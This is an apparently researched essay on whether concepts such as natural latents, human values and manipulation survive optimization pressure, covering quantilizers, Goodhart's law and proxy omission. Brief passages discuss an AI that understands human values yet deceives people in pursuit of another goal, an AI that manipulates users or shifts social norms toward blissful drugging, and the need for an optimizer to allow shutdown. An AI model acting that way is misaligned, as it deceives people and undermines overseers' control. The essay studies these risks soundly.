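For example, suppose a marble starts in one of two rooms, each with ten positions. At every step it jumps to a random position in its room, except that one time in a million it jumps to a random position in the other room. Given the starting room, the starting position doesn't help predict where the marble ends up, so the starting room mediates exactly. After 100 steps, the starting room is also nearly redundant, because the chance that the marble has changed rooms is only about 1 in 10,000, and the final position leaves just 0.0015 bits of uncertainty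 about the starting room. After a million steps, that uncertainty is 0.99 bits and the latent is almost useless.

### From observed settings to new ones

A conserved latent may be safe under any pressure or may fail easily, depending on whether a law of physics or a removable barrier conserves it. If somebody wedges the marble's door open so that one jump in ten leads to the other room, 100 steps are enough to destroy the latent, much as opening the valve does for the gas. But while an optimizer can move electric charge from place to place, as far as anyone knows, nothing can change the total. Whether a patient is alive or a forest is standing may stay the same for years, but only because of conditions that an optimizer could change.

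The telephone theorem has a similar gap. In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answered that the episode would be a natural abstraction within the cone of air that carries the signal, but not elsewhere. The heart rates of people in a house normally make no difference a mile away, but they can if someone builds an antenna to transmit them. An agent that can build things can therefore add channels to those that already exist.

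When nobody knows what keeps a latent constant, we have to rely more on its recurrence across settings as evidence that it will hold. Suppose a concept works in all of 300 settings drawn at random from some large collection. By a standard rule of thumb, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 percent of the collection. That is reassuring for someone who will meet one more random setting, but an optimizer that can search 10,000 settings might still find up to about a hundred failures. The calculation also doesn't apply to settings from outside the collection. One theorem covers latents that stay natural when a mixture of known settings is reweighted, but an optimizer may build a setting that was never in the mixture.

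A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* defended proofs by arguing that a proof shows a method works whenever certain assumptions hold, while "this has worked previously" may depend on any number of unstated conditions that the previous cases shared. In most ordinary cases, one such condition is that no powerful optimizer was trying to produce an extreme value of the concept.

Wentworth's own example of a concept that generalizes is force. He thinks people trust it largely because of the extremely robust experimental relationship between force, mass and acceleration, F = ma. That relationship kept recurring for more than two centuries, in everything from cannonballs to planets. But it fails in particle accelerators, which are built to reach extreme speeds. At 99 percent of the speed of light, making a particle go faster takes about 356 times as much force as F = ma predicts. Physicists kept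 the concept of force, defined as the rate of change of momentum, and gave up the simple formula. So recurrence was a good guide to which concept would last, but not to whether its familiar relationships would hold at the extreme.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents could help scientists choose concepts that outlast their theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between them, then a natural latent of the old theory carries over to the new one. But this guarantee covers only what the old theory predicted correctly, which excludes the fast particles.

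Wentworth also distinguishes mathematical abstractions, such as information, from physical ones, such as water bottles. He says a theory of abstraction and some more mathematics should be enough for the mathematical ones, while the physical ones may also require data about our particular world. Mutual information is mathematical, so its guarantees follow from definitions that no optimizer can alter. Temperature and trees are physical. In 2022, Wentworth acknowledged that his probabilistic framework could not handle mathematical abstractions such as groups and fields. Mutual information, his clearest example of a True Name, is therefore little evidence about the concepts his theory of abstraction described best.

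### A natural concept and the proxy that points to it

Wentworth made a cautious case for relying on natural concepts in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He considered whether an AI system might come to pursue human values without special effort by its developers. A complete physical simulation of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but it would be hard to say which parts of the simulation are the trees. Many neural networks, by contrast, have a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons that responds to trees. Wentworth argued that this happens because a network with limited capacity needs compact summaries of whatever matters at a distance. He gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would also contain a simple representation of human values.

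Developers would then train a second system, with access to the first, on data about what people want. Such data is always a proxy for what people actually value. Wentworth hopes the data would be so noisy that the second system could score well just by using the first system's existing representation of human values as "a proxy for our proxy".

The data would have to be good enough to single out human values, but too poor for the system to work out how people had produced it and aim for a high score directly. Wentworth warned that such data might not exist. If the first step succeeded, he gave the second a 10 to 20 percent chance. He gave the whole path about a 10 percent chance of working in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term.

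Byrnes thought 10 percent was "much too high". He argued that "human values" could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, but he himself would not recognize that concept from ten examples. The phrase could also mean whatever people mean when they use it. A system could easily learn that meaning from language, but it is full of contradictions, and an AI that maximized it might produce endless displays of virtue and do little to improve the world. Byrnes also wanted much more work on detecting when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. Wentworth replied that he was fairly confident only that the inputs to human values, such as the trees, cars and other people that humans care about, are natural. He was much less confident about the values themselves, for the reasons Byrnes gave.

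This is a big concession, because even if the concepts "tree" and "person" hold up perfectly under optimization pressure, a goal also has to specify what should happen to trees and people.

Other commenters on *Alignment By Default* doubted that training would pick out the right representation. One pointed out that in ordinary data, human values correlate with smiles, dopamine, money and presses of a reward button. A system that optimized this whole cluster hard enough might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Wentworth replied that his tree examples came from a network that generates images and is trained against a second network, which is trained to detect the fakes. If the first network had represented green things instead of trees, the second should have been able to use that error to detect its images. But the second network learns from ordinary pictures, so this tests the concept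 on roughly the base distribution. Donald Hobson added that the whole network must encode trees somewhere, but the neuron researchers had found might encode only greenery. Wentworth found that plausible.

Wentworth and a commenter also disagreed about borderline cases. Wentworth compared "tree" to a bell-shaped cluster of points, whose centre and spread can be definite even when it is unclear whether some outlying point belongs. The commenter answered that this works for bell curves but not for every shape. An L-shaped region, for example, can be cut into two rectangles in two ways, and nothing in the data favours either. The commenter predicted that two networks with different training data would often disagree about how much of a tree an odd case is. Wentworth's comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks fuzzy edges make a concept meaningless, but it is less helpful with an optimizer,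 which may end up far from the centre.

Chris Leong raised what may be the most damaging problem. A system that predicts people well will have a concept of human values, if one exists, but it will also have concepts of what various groups say about values. If the training data consists of things people said, the concepts of what groups say will fit it better. Wentworth called this a great explanation of why he expected the plan to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was true. Vanessa Kosoy made the related point in a later review of the post that natural concepts can reduce the data needed to learn human values, but not to zero, and that the remaining data still has to be related to human values somehow.

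Having a concept is also different from pursuing it. Wentworth argued that if a goal is natural, a trained system is less likely to end up with a rough approximation of it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the system might learn the concept well as part of its picture of the world and still have some other goal. It could then deceive people by using its accurate understanding of what they want.

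Wentworth thought that success would be close to the best possible outcome. A system that pursued a basically correct model of human values would try to give its successors an even better one, so small errors might shrink over time. But this would require the training process to settle on the natural concept and stay there. A commenter, algon33, asked whether the plan would be safe from optimization pressure because few other natural concepts lie close to human values. Wentworth said this was basically the idea, but the strategy "will fall apart" if the system converges on the true optimum of its training objective. It would then be pursuing the proxy itself, so even if a perfectly natural concept is available, the plan works only if the optimization is weak enough or the data poor enough.

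## The view that the fault lies in maximizing, not in the concept

Wentworth's plan needed a good concept and an optimizer that didn't push it too hard. Some people think the second condition matters more. An agent applies its concepts only to the states it visits or considers, so a concept's flaws elsewhere may do no harm. Carol's median, for example, is a poor summary of coins that are almost exactly fair, but that hardly matters until somebody looks for such coins. On this view, people should worry less about finding concepts that survive any amount of optimization pressure, and build agents that apply less of it.

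### Having values without maximizing a score

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, thinks human values already work like this. He describes valuing something as having a collection of influences on one's decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have one influence that makes them reach for it when they see it, another that makes them plan to get some when they are hungry, and a third that makes them salivate at the word. Without the third, they would still value candy. Two people can also have slightly different concepts of candy and both end up with plenty of it.

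The influences don't have to be good in every situation, either. Turner describes a man who is kind except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this, he has a reason to avoid that house whenever he is somewhere else.

Turner contrasts this with an agent that aims for a high score from an evaluator. A mother who wants her son to work hard at school could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he will look for any plan she would rate highly, so she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. He would have no reason to look for plans that fool her if he cared about the work itself.

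Every evaluation contains errors, and choosing the highest-rated option favours options whose errors inflate their ratings. This is the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. A researcher who compares three projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but the result won't be terrible. An agent that searched all possible plans for the highest rating might find a plan to simulate a malign superintelligence, which then tricks the agent into rating the plan highly. Turner argues that an agent that wanted diamonds and could reason about its own thinking would foresee that such a search yields few diamonds, so it wouldn't run it. He doubts that anything in his own brain computes a True Name of his values, but he still manages to pursue them.

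Steven Byrnes replied that this only hides the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that values diamonds directly. The AI may find something that fits its own concept of a diamond but not the programmer's. The programmer will think the AI has exploited an error, but by the AI's standards it has found a clever way to make a lot of diamonds, which it has no reason to avoid.

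The gas example shows a limit of Turner's argument. An agent that wants hot gas, and knows that a thermometer can give a false reading, will not hold a match to the thermometer. But if its concept of hot gas is only that the left half is hot, it will build the sorter and see nothing wrong. Turner's agent avoids the errors it can recognize, and to recognize them it needs a concept that draws on more than one part of the system.

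Another commenter objected that a capable AI's plans will be strongly selected no matter how the AI thinks, so people still need a reason to expect the selection to favour good outcomes. Turner agrees that values "optimize the world". But an agent that greatly changes the world then has to apply its concepts to the world it has made. Turner also imagines a critic saying that a smarter agent implicitly considers more options, which brings the curse back. He answers that the agent wouldn't want to become smarter in a way that led it to delude itself. That seems right for failures the agent can predict, but failures in unfamiliar states are the hardest to predict.

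### Typical faces and maximal faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how accurate a learned concept has to be. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, so that if a single component such as boredom were left out, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators almost never forget the nose. Nearly all the portraits on a website of computer-generated faces look normal, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but she expects systems that learn from many examples to make much smaller mistakes.

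Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that if you ask such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

The commenters who discussed this disagreed about what "most face-like" means. One pointed out that these generators turn random numbers into faces, and that setting every number to its most probable value produces a normal face. Another replied that this gives the most typical face, but someone pursuing a goal wants the one that scores highest. For example, a person who wants a really good essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which might be a single word.

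Grace's example is good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important, but it is little help in judging whether the score a network assigns is safe to maximize. People who blame maximizing can accept both points. Some image generators push towards a higher score and use a model of what images usually look like to limit that push. Without that limit, the results are nightmarish. One commenter suspected that an image designed to excite a person's own face-detecting circuits as much as possible would look just as strange. People can still recognize faces because they rarely see such images.

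### Quantilizers

"Don't maximize" is vague advice. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, and an agent that aims to make just a few trillion paperclips may still treat people as obstacles.

Jessica Taylor worked out a more precise form of restraint, the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random, according to γ, from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

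Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 that the utility function leaves out. The quantilizer takes an action in the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never takes any other. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ_top [γ(a)/q] · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_all γ(a) · c(a).

The expected value of any cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q, the selection ratio, however poorly the utility function reflects that cost. A similar bound applies to natural latents.

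MIRI's example of a dangerous maximizer is a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose that one in a million of the plans a human trader would come up with causes a crash, and that a crash does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $1,000 per plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, so its expected damage is at most $100,000. It reaches that limit only if all the crash-causing plans rank in the top 1 percent by profit. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, a maximizer chooses it every time and does $1 billion of damage.

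Those figures are for a single decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the quantilizer's chance of causing at least one crash could reach 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for the human trader. Plans with many steps have the same problem. An agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps can make some sequences of actions about a million times more likely than they would be without that selection. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

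The post *when to use quantilization*, which restates Taylor's theorems, explains why a similar-looking remedy fails. An agent that maximizes utility minus a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on one fixed action, and if that action does huge hidden harm, the agent causes it every time. A quantilizer is protected because it spreads its choices out. Taylor also proved that if we limit how much more likely any action may become, no strategy within the limit gets more expected utility than quantilizing.

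The bound holds only if hidden effects can do harm but not good. Suppose half of all actions do $1 billion of unnoticed good, and the other half do $1 billion of unnoticed harm. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this the right model for fully general tasks, whose effects may spread very far. Quantilizers look better suited to narrower jobs, where people's ordinary actions do little harm and doing somewhat better than people is enough.

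### When harder optimization hurts

As long as the hidden effects are all costs, Taylor's bound holds whichever actions carry them. Someone who knows more about a proxy's errors can say when restraint is needed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and keep only the candidates with the highest values of M. If the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

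| Goal | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though its correlation with the proxy among the selected candidates slowly fades |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises and then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
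| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The proxy and the goal become negatively correlated |

The reason is that the error distribution determines how much more likely a candidate with a goal value of 1 is to pass a high threshold than a candidate with a goal value of 0. With normal errors, the better candidate's advantage grows as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, it stays the same at every high threshold. With power-law errors, it shrinks toward zero. For one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the better candidate is about 5.7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.05 times as likely to pass a threshold of 50. Almost every candidate that passes 50 does so because of a very large error, and such errors are equally likely for good and bad candidates.

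A high correlation is therefore little reassurance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that with thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half of candidates may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. But if the errors are normal, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until selection reaches roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

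You can't tell from the naturality error which of these cases applies. Suppose there are a million weather stations whose true temperatures follow a bell curve around 15°C, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Their thermometers are accurate, except that one in 10,000 is broken and displays a random number between 0 and 1,000. The broken thermometers add less than a thousandth of a bit to the average uncertainty about a station's temperature. But there are about a hundred of them, and nearly all read higher than the hottest station's true temperature. If you picked the 50 stations with the highest readings, all 50 would have broken thermometers.

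Errors that depend on the goal can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has the thickest tail where the goal's value is lowest. Stricter selection then lowers the goal's value without limit.

They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually becomes hooked on whatever it shows. The proxy underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score gets 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that does best on the goal.

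*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyzes two cases without assuming that the goal and the error are independent. In the first, they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Selecting on the proxy then raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation between the goal and the error. In the second, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and very large errors occur mostly when the goal is close to zero. Strict selection on the proxy then drives the goal towards zero, its minimum.

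A thinner tail makes this second case worse. Suppose the smallest possible error is 1 and selection keeps only proxy values above 100. If the probability density of the error falls off as the cube of its size, the goal averages about 1/10,000. If the density falls off as the fifth power, the goal averages about 1/100,000,000, because an error that large occurs only when the goal is even closer to zero. So knowing how thick the tail is may not be enough when the error and the goal are linked.

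### When the proxy leaves something out

Optimization can also do harm when every measurement is perfect. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example in which the things that matter are happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best possible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer maximizes x alone. Starting from (3, 3), it might take this path:

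| Happiness x | Beauty y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so happiness rises without reducing beauty. After that, every gain in happiness takes resources away from beauty, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. Giving up the last unit adds only 0.08 units of happiness.

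This example is based on a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. They proved that maximizing a proxy pushes every feature it leaves out down to its minimum. If a left-out feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for something the proxy includes.

This is the mistake Yudkowsky worried about, a component of value set to zero. But the example also supports Grace, who expects learned values to contain small errors and no omissions. If the proxy were x + 0.9y, which undervalues beauty by a tenth, maximizing it would give a true utility only 0.004 below the best possible, compared with 2.4 below when the proxy leaves beauty out.

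Pushing a feature to its minimum isn't always bad overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed a further condition, Compactness. It requires that for any level of true utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded region, even if one ignores the features' minimum values. They proved that under this condition, maximizing a proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low if the minimum of some feature the proxy leaves out is low enough.

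Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be that low. From a starting point of (2, 2), maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25, although Compactness holds. If beauty could fall to −10, the same optimizer would end at about −5.7. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. One could compress x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The proxy would fail just as before, but Compactness would no longer hold.

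Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every truly optimal state, at least one left-out feature is above its minimum. It guarantees that maximizing the proxy misses the true optimum. Actual Balance requires that some left-out feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. It guarantees that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. The starting point (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because the total can't exceed 4.25 without beauty, but the starting point (2, 2) doesn't.

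These conditions seem closer to what people fear about proxies, though they describe only where the optimizer ends up, not how soon it gets there. They also show that a perfect concept doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Happiness means the same thing at 4.25 as at 3, and the optimizer measures it without error, but the outcome is still bad.

Neth suggests "chill optimization": pursuing the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. In the example, this would stop near 6.58. People would need to tell only whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. Even that may be difficult when harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes. If an AI system is doing the optimizing, stopping also requires that the system let people switch it off.

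### The price of restraint

An agent that stays close to familiar actions will rarely find unfamiliar solutions. Suppose a human researcher would propose the best treatment for some disease once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates such researchers would propose it at most once in ten million. To propose it reliably, the quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion, and Taylor's bound would then allow hidden harm to rise a billionfold. That is more than enough to make the one-in-a-million crash in the stock market example a certainty. If the base distribution gives the treatment no probability, the quantilizer will never propose it, whatever the value of q.

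Imitation is limited in a similar way. *when to use quantilization* points out that systems that imitate human reasoning might think much faster than people, but essentially could not think better. A commenter on Grace's faces predicted that an image generator trained on every kind of image except faces would probably not produce good faces if it were pushed towards a high face score while its images were kept typical. The commenter added that most good futures would also look very strange to people today, so an agent restricted to typical plans could not reach them.

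Someone else in that discussion replied that a system can retrain on its own results and gradually learn to do new things, much as people learn to plan for unfamiliar futures. But retraining changes the base distribution. After ten rounds that each keep the top tenth of the results, some outcomes could be ten billion times as likely as at the start, so ten mild optimizers in a row can be as dangerous as one strong one.

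A more promising suggestion is to penalize uncertainty instead of novelty. The agent would lower its estimate of each plan by, say, five standard deviations. If an unfamiliar plan might be very good, the agent would first test it on a small scale. The penalty would shrink as the uncertainty did, so the agent could still adopt new plans, though slowly. This requires the agent to know how uncertain it is. If it is badly overconfident about some kinds of plan, a wide search will tend to pick out those plans.

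## The view that some concepts have no settled meaning at the extremes

An agent can learn a lot about the effects of unfamiliar plans by testing them on a small scale. But people might know every fact about a proposed future, such as one full of artificial minds in constant bliss, and still disagree about whether anyone in it is happy. Some people conclude that the ordinary concept of happiness has no settled meaning in such cases, so there is no correct answer for an optimizer to get wrong.

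A concept with no settled meaning at the extremes poses a different problem from a proxy that stops tracking its goal. Robert Wadlow's height was a bad guide to his skill at basketball, but there was a fact about how well he could play. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write a proxy as the goal plus an error, which assumes that the goal has a value for every candidate. If the goal has no value in some states, the error is undefined there, and better measurement won't help.

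The sorted gas is a mild case. Asked for its temperature, a physicist would give one number for each half, and nobody would think there was also a single true temperature to find. This becomes a problem when someone's goal is defined in terms of temperature, because they need to rank the new states, and a pair of numbers doesn't provide a ranking by itself.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

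Yudkowsky expects different minds to share some kinds of concepts more than others. In his 2024 reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which reconstructs Yudkowsky's views, he said he expects noticeable overlap in concepts that only predict nature, less in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

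Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Whether people call a proof easy depends on how much effort a human mind needs to understand it, though they talk as if easiness were a property of the proof itself. An AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, with no single category that matches "easy". Yudkowsky allowed that this concept may be general enough to have a translation, but he called human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

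Asked for more examples, someone in the thread listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another commenter disputed "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say that the couple were never married while a neighbour says that they were. This seems different from the problem with a reflective concept like "easy for me", which nobody can spell out without describing themselves. The priest and the neighbour could each state a rule that mentions only ceremonies and legal records, and an AI could learn either one.

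The commenters also disagreed about whether human values are reflective in this sense. One thought they are not, because an observer can describe what an animal values without sharing those values. Another answered that much of what people value is their own condition, such as being happy or having some control over their future. By contrast, a robot that minimizes the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that involves the robot only if the robot is blue.

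A third commenter accepted that values depend on what goes on inside people, but pointed out that human behaviour does too. Anything that predicts people well should therefore represent what they want, and perhaps what they would want after more thought. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. A critic replied that human values may have no right answer, because neither what people say they want nor what they might endorse on reflection is coherent far from ordinary life.

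Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do, but thought it might still need the concept to predict people. He also wanted a strong AI mainly for hard science and engineering at first, and thought that work shouldn't require many reflective concepts.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth could both be right. If the observables are one person's reactions to several large batches of proofs, that person's threshold for "easy" could be a natural latent, and anyone whose model explained what the batches had in common could work it out. But an optimizer can change the person as well as the proofs. A cook who wants dinner to be more appealing can improve the food or serve it so late that the guests are very hungry. Hunger changes which foods are appealing to the guests, but not which foods are apples.

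### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes thinks this problem affects several concepts that people want AI systems to respect. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility look simple only within an everyday picture of free will, in which a person's wants have no earlier cause.

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say Bob manipulated Ahmed because we trace the press back to what Bob wanted. If we traced it back to Ahmed's own wishes, we would call it his free choice. We usually stop tracing at somebody's free will, but Ahmed's wishes also have causes, including his biology, his situation and the people he talks to. Byrnes argues that the better an observer can predict those wishes, the less sense it makes to ask whether Ahmed is expressing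 his own will.

An AI that talks to people will change what they want, since even plain facts can do that. We tend to call the change "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't. Byrnes looked for a better way to draw the line, a True Name in Wentworth's sense, and found none that solved his problem:

| An AI manipulates someone if... | Objection |
|---|---|
| it changes what they would have wanted had it done nothing | Honest information often does this too |
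| it moves them away from what they would conclude after ideal reflection | Ideal reflection may have no definite result, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to care about something so abstract |
| it aims at a particular change in what they want | A good teacher aims to change beliefs, and desires change along with them |
| they stop acting as an agent | Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips can still pursue them cleverly |
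| people judge the interaction to be bad | Human judgment and culture can themselves shift over time |

Byrnes worries that an AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible, and also wanted to follow social norms, might slowly shift the norms towards keeping everyone drugged and blissful. It could regard each step as helpful advice. Byrnes isn't sure this would happen, but he doesn't trust the AI's desire to follow norms to restrain its desire to maximize pleasure.

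Temperature doesn't have the same weakness, even though it is useful only to observers who can't track every atom. An observer who could track them all could still calculate the temperature from their motion. By contrast, if Byrnes is right, no amount of detail about Ahmed's brain would let anyone work out which of his wishes had no cause.

In the best reply in the comments, Wentworth says he thinks a general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into subproblems and handing each to a copy of the same problem-solver. The part of the mind trying to dry a sweater could do its job better by taking over the part planning the rest of the evening. If parts did this freely, the mind could never finish anything complicated. Any strong general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from hijacking one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive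 at the same way. That would be a concept of non-manipulation that doesn't depend on free will, although he admits that his argument doesn't identify what the concept is.

Byrnes answered that people don't have separate modules like this. Someone drying a sweater keeps the evening in mind throughout, much as someone looking at one corner of a painting remembers the rest. Another commenter thought Wentworth's point still holds, because a person who needs to buy food will set a reminder but won't seriously consider vomiting to be hungrier at the shop. Both actions would steer the person's later self, so something must make one kind of steering acceptable and the other not.

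Even so, Wentworth's argument is hard to apply to an AI and a person. Within one mind, the overall plan determines what counts as hijacking, so the sweater counts if the evening suffers for it. An AI and the person it advises have no overall plan that covers them both, unless that plan is what the person really wants, which Byrnes thinks is unsettled.

Demski suggested asking whether people regard a change in their opinions as legitimate. For example, many people don't want to try heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more. This test at least lets people judge a change before it happens, but Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes found "legitimacy" more helpful than "manipulation", though he didn't think it was a True Name either.

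Other commenters accepted something less exact. One proposed telling an obedient AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. A critic replied that an AI with some other goal might find methods of persuasion that the user would accept at the time but would reject if someone described them in advance. The user would then have two standards, and the instruction doesn't specify which one the AI should follow.

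### Happiness and the tails

The person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip, even though the two are closely correlated. People call this "the tails come apart". The blogger Scott Alexander has applied the idea to concepts, beginning with happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

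Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't determine which ingredient of happiness matters most, so two children may learn slightly different concepts without noticing.

Suppose that life satisfaction and positive emotion follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.99. Ann has learned to judge happiness by satisfaction, and Ben by emotion. If they compare two random people, they will agree about 95 percent of the time on who is happier, and most of their disagreements will be close calls. Now suppose somebody can design new minds by dividing a fixed number of units between satisfaction and emotion. Ann's ideal mind has no emotion at all, so Ben gives it a score of zero. The examples they learned from don't show that either of them is wrong.

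The problem may be worse for morality. In a passage quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Alexander says that utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken far enough, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religion recommends singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares the two systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and end on opposite sides of the map. He doubts that diverging tails are still the right metaphor, because a man with a very strong arm at least has a good grip, whereas the believer would consider the rats an abomination.

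This argument depends on a view about ethics. Alexander says it is a problem for people who, like him, think morality has to do with our own conception of it. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, at most one of the lines goes to the right place and the others are bad proxies, as in the ordinary form of Goodhart's law.

Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of posts on Goodhart's law, extends the point from morality to one person's desires. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that even complete knowledge of someone's brain may leave several acceptable accounts of what they want. He doesn't think we should treat these as rival guesses about one hidden truth. If he is right, an AI that was merely uncertain about our values would mistakenly expect more evidence to settle the question.

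Steiner illustrated this with a thermostat in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. One can say that it wants its sensor, the whole room or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three descriptions. People are harder to interpret, because someone who drives to work may be irrationally risking the survival they want, or may rationally want other things more.

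A commenter objected that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that rule some outcomes in and others out. If there were no fact about what people want, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. This is a good objection to the claim that human goals are wholly indefinite, but Steiner needs only the weaker claim that they are indefinite in some cases. Removing the oxygen from the atmosphere may be wrong on every acceptable account of what people want, even if those accounts differ about the blissful minds. An optimizer's actions could then be plainly wrong in some extreme states and neither right nor wrong in others.

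### Carlsmith's worry about other people

Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's argument about the fragility of value for AI wouldn't also apply to other people. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin everything, then most humans might be "paperclippers relative to each other", no better as rulers of the universe than a machine that wants only paperclips.

His examples are people who have a lot in common. Some of his friends would accept a life of ideal experiences in a simulation, which Yudkowsky counts as one way a future could lose its value. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians often think alike, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Classical utilitarians might even split over slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. A person's values also change after a book or a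 love affair, so you could trust only your present self.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks that many people would bring about something far better than paperclips, and that anyone who uses the argument against AI should explain when and why similar values diverge. He calls one possible answer, that all humans would agree after enough reflection, a convenient assumption that nobody has defended.

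If my concept of happiness doesn't settle what to think of the blissful minds, a neighbour who decides the matter one way hasn't yet departed from anything I want. This eases the most suspicious version of the worry, which assumes that I already have exact values that everyone else misses. But I might later decide the other way and find my neighbour's universe worthless.

Carlsmith's readers offered other replies in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One suggested that people's values partly refer to one another's, which keeps them from diverging at the extremes. If part of what Ann wants is for Ben to get what he wants, her ideal future has to include something Ben would recognize as good.

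How well this works depends on how strong the tie is and how quickly extra resources lose value to Ann. Suppose she gives Ben's wishes half the weight of her own and maximizes the weighted total. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, she will keep everything. If every doubling of a person's share is worth the same amount, she will give Ben a third.

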